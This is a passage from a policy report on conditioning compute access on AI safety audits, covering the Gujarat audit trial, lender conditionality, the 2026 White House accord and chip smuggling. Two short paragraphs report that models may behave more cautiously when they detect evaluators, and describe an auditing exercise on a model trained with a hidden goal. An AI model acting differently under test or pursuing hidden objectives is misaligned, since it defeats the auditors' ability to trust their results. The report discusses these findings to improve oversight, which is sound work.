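| A document exists | A signed testing plan or report | Write the plan and ignore it |
| A process ran | Logs of the tests, tied to the exact version of the model on sale | Choose easy tests, or ignore the results |
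| The recipient achieved an outcome | Outside experts try to get dangerous help from the released model and fail | Hope that the experts missed something |

Most of the conditions in earlier sections are at the first level. EuroHPC asks for a final report, and banks reporting under the Equator Principles mostly count projects. Secure data environments reach the second level because the custodian runs the machines and can see what users do. Identity checks establish who the recipient is but provide no information about its conduct.

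In the first section's model, a recipient would spend up to $10 million on compliance. If a convincing report costs $50,000, proper testing costs $5 million and the gatekeeper only reads the report, a cynical recipient will buy the report and skip the testing. Threatening to withhold something more valuable doesn't help, because it only makes the recipient more certain to file a report.

### Auditors in Gujarat

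The best evidence that better checks can change conduct comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had been required to file a yearly report from an outside auditor they chose and paid.

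The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and required their members to have relevant degrees. A firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for filing false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

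The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

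Near the end of the trial, the researchers had the colleges repeat readings at some of the ordinary plants too, so they could compare the two systems. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that filed a report in the second year | 64% | 70% |
| Chimney-dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
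| Chimney-dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: reported compliance minus compliance in back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors. The difference in how many plants filed a report was not statistically significant, so a regulator that only counted documents would have concluded that the reform had no effect.

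The plants also changed their conduct. Average pollution fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think those plants responded most because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

These results give a rough idea of how far an audit reform can raise p, the chance that a gatekeeper catches a breach. In the ordinary system, back-checks found that about 44% of readings were over the limit, while auditors reported about 16%, or roughly one in three of the true violations. In the reformed system, the figures were about 39% and 33%, so auditors reported roughly six in seven. If the regulator punished every reported violation and a recipient stood to lose $40 million, the reform would raise the most the recipient would spend on compliance from about $14 million to about $34 million.

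The trial can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. They argue that each part depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency no matter how many readings the colleges repeated.

### What carries over to AI

An auditor chosen and paid by an AI developer has the same conflict of interest, because the developer can take its business elsewhere after a bad report. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones, and prices in Gujarat suggest this had happened there. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally could work for AI too, perhaps with a levy on developers to fund the audits.

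AI safety is much harder to measure than chimney dust. Gujarat's limit for chimney dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and back-checkers used the same standard procedures. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. If outside experts fail to get dangerous help from a model, this shows only that they failed in the time they had. A second team might succeed by asking differently, even if the first was honest and careful.

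Back-checks could still expose invented results. An independent team would rerun a random fifth of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model and compare the scores. This wouldn't reveal whether the auditor had chosen the wrong tests.

AI models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. The problem was simpler in Gujarat, where auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could have run its filters just for the visit. The back-checkers' unannounced visits were one solution, but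 an auditor can't easily disguise a test of an AI model as an ordinary conversation.

There are also far fewer AI developers and auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, so a plant was unlikely to be assigned a friendly one. If only three or four firms can evaluate a frontier model, and all of them hope for other work from the same few developers, random assignment gives much less protection. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

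Without a measure of safety, regulators can still test the auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Anthropic tried a version of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A regulator could use such exercises to certify auditors and to decide what access they need, though an auditor who finds a planted flaw may still miss one nobody has thought of.

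### Reforms promised to the World Bank and the IMF

Accurate reports changed conduct in Gujarat partly because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities such as electricity at about one in ten of the plants. International lenders have often been unwilling to impose access conditions with consequences this severe.

From the 1980s the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent money to poorer countries on condition that they reform their economies, for example by cutting subsidies or selling state companies. Research on these loans mainly found that governments carried out far fewer reforms than they promised, and that domestic politics explained which reforms happened much better than the lender's actions did. *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) examined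 272 World Bank programmes, of which roughly a third failed. A few political facts, such as whether the government had been elected and how long it had been in power, correctly predicted success or failure in about three-quarters of cases. The number of conditions and the staff time the Bank spent on a programme made no difference once the researchers accounted for the Bank putting more effort into difficult cases. *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* (Ivanova, Mayer and colleagues, 2003) reached a similar conclusion about the IMF.

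In *The Failure of Conditionality* (1997), the economist Paul Collier describes how Kenya's government promised the World Bank the same agricultural reform four times in 15 years and received money each time. The Bank knew about the earlier broken promises, so better information would not have helped. Its staff were under pressure to lend, and a country that lost its new loans might have stopped repaying old ones.

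Countries also tended to make the changes that lenders could most easily see. *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?* (Andrews, 2010) compared assessments of how 31 African governments managed their budgets. Laws and procedures had improved more than practice, and governments were better at preparing budgets than at following them.

The World Bank later moved towards requiring reforms before it pays. This prevents a government from taking the money and doing nothing, but the required step is often a new law or plan, which is still a document. The government can also reverse that step after the money arrives.

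Large AI developers may be more like these borrowers than like Gujarat's textile plants. The regulator could disconnect one small plant without much harm to the state, but a government that sees its leading AI companies as essential to national security has strong reasons to forgive them. It would have less trouble enforcing conditions on a start-up that receives a grant of computing time. The research on loans also suggests that conditions work best on recipients who already want to comply, such as a developer whose safety staff need an argument for more time.

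### The White House Accord's auditors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended), including its risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them independently. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

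The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. None of the deadlines requires an auditor to finish any work.

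A company can therefore meet the December deadlines with documents alone: an organisation chart, a signed contract and a published timetable. That is a reasonable start, since a company needs an auditor before it can be audited, but it will be months before anyone can judge whether the audits examine the right things.

The companies choose the auditors, as plants did in Gujarat, and presumably pay them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so an auditor could review controls it helped design. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of auditors' work. Her firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from such rules, but the criticism is sound. Her remedies may not go far enough, because qualification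 rules did little in Gujarat while plants could still choose their auditors.

If auditors were chosen centrally, someone would have to be trusted to choose them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research. The obvious official candidate to assign auditors is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Any body that assigns auditors would need to be independent of both the White House and the companies.

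Each company seems to be free to decide what auditors will be allowed to see. The most detailed public offer comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

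Chiodo told Krywko that reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose of an audit, and that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he also worries that auditors who have desks at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people they have befriended. Gujarat dealt with this tension by letting auditors get close and sending someone else to check their work, which seems more practical than keeping auditors at a distance.

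Access to resources does not appear to depend on what the auditors find. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Nvidia signed the accord and sells chips to other signatories, but the published commitments contain no provision for it to withhold chips from a company that fails an audit. In the model, a company that breaks the accord loses none of V, so the accord gives it no reason to spend on compliance. Any reason to comply must come from outside the model, such as the company's reputation with customers, its own concern about safety, or fear that Congress will legislate if the accord fails.

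The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 had mixed results. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments. The average score was 54%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%. The researchers scored what companies had publicly disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose this would have scored badly, and one that described its safeguards well might have scored better than it deserved.

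### Technical checks on compute

Technical checks avoid some of these problems because they rely on physical measurements rather than opinion. They can't yet show whether a developer has tested a model properly, but they can verify some of the facts that other conditions depend on.

Cloud companies' billing records are the most mature of these checks. They show the most computing a customer could have done with that provider. No law appears to make American providers report customers' training runs to a regulator, though the November 2026 remote-access rule gives data centres abroad a reason to count the computing power they supply to Chinese companies.

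Workload classification distinguishes training from inference without reading the customer's code or data, but it provides only statistical evidence. Its use for enforcement is still at the research stage, and no law appears to require it. It can't confirm that a developer has run safety tests, because testing a model by putting questions to it looks much like ordinary use.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check the training process itself. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would later submit a record of its training run, and an inspector would repeat short parts of the run to see whether the resulting weights matched the fingerprints.

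The inspector would only need to examine a random sample of chips. If a developer used 1,000 of its 10,000 chips for an undeclared training run, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of the 1,000 (1 − 0.9³⁰). The inspector could then discover the undeclared run. The scheme would need changes to chips' software or hardware, and no government requires it or appears to have used it.

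Location verification can check where a chip is by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within two milliseconds from a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as the key is still secret, but a slow one is ambiguous because ordinary network delays are common. Even an exact location would not rule out remote use by a customer in another country.

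The chip industry's public and private statements differ on whether chip tracking is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, that tracking was feasible. Foster said they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. It has since decided to require some foreign cloud companies to use its monitoring software, which suggests that at least part of the technology works.

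No American law requires location checks yet. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) considers this much too slow.

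In early December, lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of stricter chip-export measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support probably improves the Act's chances.

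The Act's effect would depend heavily on which mechanism the Commerce Department chose. The options include signals from the chip, inspections of the data centre and statements by the company. Signals and inspections can provide evidence of where the chips are, but a company's statement alone cannot. Rehman objects that the Act calls only for "periodic" inspections, which would let a smuggler prepare if the dates were predictable.

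## Can those who are refused get the resource elsewhere?

An audit can change a developer's conduct only if the developer needs something from whoever demands the audit. A developer that would rather avoid the audit can look for another supplier. US chip controls are the largest test so far of how often developers find one. Since October 2022, the controls have denied the best chips to Chinese companies that have plenty of money and strong reasons to look for other suppliers.

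### How many restricted chips reached China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS started from cases in the press, assumed ranges for the number of smuggling operations and the size of their orders, and ran many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. In the median result, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year. CNAS also counted 132 online listings for restricted chips in China, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it thought the sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

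Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two separate calculations. One starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the processing speed of one H100.) Epoch AI reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increases it to account for undiscovered smuggling. Its median assumption is that a quarter of smuggling has been discovered, which means counting each known chip as four, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

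The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each sells in a year. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI also converted two other estimates into H100-equivalents, one by CNAS and one by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. The brackets give 90% ranges.

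| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales largely from CNAS.

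Two unproven cases also account for about 90% of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations. One involves servers made by the American company Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of those chips when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total falls by more than a third. Epoch AI's estimate would fall by less, because it already allowed for the possibility that no Megaspeed chips were smuggled.

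SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, gives a higher figure. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China, and the firm repeated the figure in December. At the first section's rate of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million of them. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the figure to as many as 1.5 million chips. Both numbers are near the top of Epoch AI's range, but SemiAnalysis seems to include chips that arrived in 2026.

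The 1.5 gigawatt figure comes from a commercial model that tracks where chips are made and where they go, so outsiders can't check it as easily as Epoch AI's estimate. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, support it with public trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost. Nanos and colleagues estimate the visible trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. These trade data are good evidence that AI servers are reaching China in large numbers, but the customs category also includes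 ordinary servers, and some of the AI servers could contain chips that BIS had licensed.

### Enforcement capacity

Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the agency's enforcement unit had more cases than it could handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Kessler said the unit had 299 positions, a budget of $122 million and 25 officials overseas. The administration has asked to raise these to 669, $301 million and 65. A congresswoman counted only 11 officers carrying out checks abroad (New Kerala, 2026), probably because she used a narrower definition.

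The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grew from a total of 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but GAO found that it had no long-term plan for the staff it needs. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double what BIS then spent on enforcement in a year.

The Commerce Department's inspector general reported in June that officers visit customers to check on less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (Commerce Department OIG (2026)). That figure covers all exports, so BIS may check AI chips more often. But most of the alleged smuggling went through Southeast Asia, so checks on direct exports to China would not have found it. A separate audit by the inspector general of checks related to Russia and Belarus found that BIS staff didn't always open an investigation after a customer failed a check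 (Commerce Department OIG (2026)). Some former officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling (CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026)).

Penalties have nevertheless risen sharply. BIS imposed $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and by July 2026 its administrative penalties for the year were double the 2025 amount. The table lists the main recent cases, drawn from Kessler's testimony, Grunewald and the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026).

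| Case | What it concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | At least $160 million of AI chips sent to China and Hong Kong | Prosecution of several defendants |
| Super Micro servers, March 2026 | About $2.5 billion of AI servers | Charges against three people, including a co-founder of the company |
| Thai front company, March 2026 | AI chips | Charges against two Americans and a Chinese national |
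| Applied Materials | Chipmaking equipment | $252 million settlement |
| Cadence | Chip-design software | $95 million penalty |
| Bosch | Electronics and car software for a company on the Entity List | $36 million in penalties |

None of the three large corporate penalties concerned AI chips. The AI chip cases are mostly criminal charges against individuals, and they take years to resolve.

Prosecutions also rarely reach whoever ends up using the chips. Epoch AI notes that selling restricted chips isn't illegal within China, so even if American investigators discover a quarter of all smuggling, a Chinese developer's chance of losing the chips it buys (p in the first section's model) is close to zero. The threat of prison makes smugglers charge more, but it gives the developer no reason to comply.

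### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

Some chips that reached Chinese companies abroad may have been sold legally, depending on how one reads the rules that applied between May 2025 and May 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule moved an existing licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies to another part of the regulations. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some companies asked whether that requirement had lapsed too.

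Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington on 29 May 2026, and that two days later BIS issued guidance stating that the requirement had applied continuously since 2023. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* also describes the guidance as a reminder of existing law. But Bloomberg reported that some officials privately believed the administration had left a gap, and that companies might have used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

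If BIS is right, sellers could face penalties for those shipments. Criminal convictions would be difficult either way, because prosecutors must prove that a seller broke the law wilfully, and a seller could point out that officials disagreed about what the law was. Unclear wording may therefore have let through chips that more staff would not have stopped.

### Legal substitutes

A Chinese developer also had several lawful ways to get computing power or do without it.

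The most important alternative was renting chips abroad. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. Megaspeed, for example, rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba. Such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

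The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route, but its deadline for existing data centres is not until February. It may also leave a gap in the United States, where Chinese companies can still legally build data centres and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. The House's January bill on remote access aims to cover some foreign use of chips hosted there, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* explains.

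Patel and colleagues think the United States was better off letting Chinese companies rent chips, because American firms earned the profits and the government could see what Chinese laboratories were doing and cut them off almost instantly. Access to rented chips can still be made conditional, unlike access to chips that are smuggled or made in China. This argument is strong for anyone who wants to attach safety conditions to compute, but weaker for officials who mainly want Chinese developers to have less of it. The government could also monitor rented chips only if data centres told it who was using them.

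Licensed purchases have been small so far. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated in March that the January 2026 rule could allow up to a million chips into China, nearly all of them Nvidia H200s. In April the Commerce Secretary said that none had yet been sold (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). Grunewald estimated that about 40,000 had arrived by November, 4% of that maximum. China may also be limiting purchases, since it restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after the United States allowed its sale again in 2025.

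Chinese-made chips are improving but scarce. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, which was more advanced than American officials had intended China to be able to make (CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*). Developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though inefficiently. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that Huawei would make millions of chips that year and then run short of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Institute for Progress calculated that all the AI chips China could make in 2026 would provide about a quarter as much computing power as a million H200s.

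More efficient training lets developers do more with the compute they have. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $5.6 million, excluding the cost of experiments and earlier models. At the rates of progress cited in the first section, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute could match the rival's current model in about seven to 25 months, but the rival would have a better model by then.

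Finally, anyone can download an open-weight model instead of training one. Many American start-ups rely on Chinese open-weight models, according to Patel and colleagues. Someone who only wants to use AI needs just enough chips to run the model, which can be very few. For this user, a downloaded model may be worth as much as access to a large training cluster, and a condition on that access has no effect.

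### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the controls have delayed Chinese developers and raised their costs, even though many restricted chips still reached China. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told Congress that the controls had hampered China despite persistent gaps. Epoch AI's figures imply that China held only about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips but not those its companies rented abroad.

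Smuggled chips can also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and in one case a seller charged $103 million for servers worth about $50 million. The markup acts as a tax that goes to smugglers instead of a government. The main counterevidence is a September 2024 Financial Times report that some Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. This is hard to explain if chips were scarce throughout China, but low demand for older chips could have lowered rents while the newest ones remained hard to get.

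On the other reading, the controls mainly helped Chinese chipmakers at the expense of American ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them a "failure" in May 2025 and said they had given local companies "the spirit" to compete, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Huang had an interest in selling to China, but his argument makes economic sense, because a Chinese chipmaker can raise money and win customers more easily when its best competitor can't sell in China.

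Some of the costs to American firms are known. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 (GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*). China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from about 22% before the first controls to 13%, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. But the falling share doesn't show how much revenue Nvidia lost, because its sales elsewhere grew greatly. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it can usually sell the chips it refuses a Chinese buyer to someone else. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China and had few other buyers for it.

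Both readings can be true over different periods, since a shortage can slow developers this year and prompt investment in new factories that supply them in five years. The evidence for a delay seems stronger so far. In 2025 CNAS could find only two notable models trained on Chinese chips among 22 developed entirely in China, so Chinese chips had not yet replaced American ones for most leading developers. The evidence that controls sped up domestic production is weaker because China had subsidised its chip industry for years before 2022.

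If controls work as a tax, the same chip should cost more to rent in China than in Singapore, and the gap should widen after each new restriction. If controls mainly stimulate Chinese production, output should rise faster than companies had planned before the restrictions, and buyers should stay with Chinese chips even when they can legally get better American ones. Researchers testing this would also have to separate the effects of limits on chips from those of limits on chipmaking equipment. Limits on chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while limits on equipment make those products harder to manufacture, so Chinese output could rise slowly because the equipment limits are working rather than because demand is weak.

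### The first weeks of the November rule

The rule on remote access is a new test of whether those who are refused compute can get it elsewhere, because it affects a large and previously legal source. Suppliers reacted before the first deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Some data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put related loans on hold.

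SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's December article. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 718,000 H100s for a year, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The rule might deprive Chinese companies of more compute than years of prosecutions did. But delayed business may resume once data centres get licences, and some of the business may have been for customers with no connection to China.

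Halting shipments to whole countries looks like over-refusal by banks. It would hurt a Malaysian hospital group waiting for servers as well as Alibaba. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of diversion and no measure of whether the rule is succeeding. Without such a measure, officials could count a fall in shipments as success even if most of the lost customers were lawful.

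SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training back to China and keep running finished models abroad. If they do, they will probably buy more Huawei chips, which would fit the second reading. If they can't get enough, their next models should arrive later or be smaller, which would fit the first. The outcome won't be clear until well into 2027.

### What the chip controls mean for other conditions

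When a country imposes a condition alone, refused customers take their money to a foreign supplier, which can use it to improve its substitute and so reduce the country's leverage. In the first section's example, if the supplier raises the value of its product from $60 million to $80 million, the most the recipient will spend on compliance falls from $10 million to $5 million.

The availability of other suppliers matters more for a safety condition than for a policy of denial. A Chinese laboratory that pays double for smuggled chips gets fewer of them, so the controls still achieve part of their purpose. But a developer that moves to a supplier with no safety condition may do no safety testing at all. The same is true of a police force that moves its surveillance system to a less careful cloud company.

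However, far fewer recipients should want to leave over a safety condition, because anyone who meets it can get the resource. Export controls often refuse a Chinese company whatever it does, so it has to find a substitute. A developer facing $5 million of tests on a $140 million training run would usually find it cheaper to run the tests than to move to weaker chips and rewrite its software. Extrapolating from the chip controls would therefore probably overstate how many customers a modest safety condition would drive away. The controls are a better guide to conditions that some recipients could never accept, such as a ban on mass surveillance for a government that wants to carry it out.

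Who would have to join depends on the substitute. For advanced chips, the United States would need only a few allies. TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, South Korea makes much of their memory, and the Netherlands and Japan supply equipment that rivals would need to build their own factories. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* acknowledges gaps between American and allied controls, especially on chipmaking equipment. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes how toolmakers in other countries won Chinese business when the United States acted alone, and recommends new incentives for allies to act together. The United States has already exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands from some rules because they adopted similar controls (CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*).

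For rented compute, the group would have to include every country with enough data centres to host a large training run, including Malaysia and the Gulf states. Those countries compete for data-centre investment, so each has a reason to check customers less strictly than the others do. The United States can put pressure on them while they need its chips, but that pressure will weaken if Huawei can supply them instead. For open-weight models, developers would have to agree before they publish, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

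China would eventually have to join too, since it makes its own chips and publishes many of the leading open models. China will not help enforce a policy meant to keep compute from its own companies, but it might accept a common test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because such a weapon would threaten China as well. In return, the United States would probably have to offer Chinese developers that pass the test something they can't get now, such as more chips. Human-rights conditions would be harder to agree on, because the Chinese government is a major buyer of the surveillance systems those conditions would restrict.
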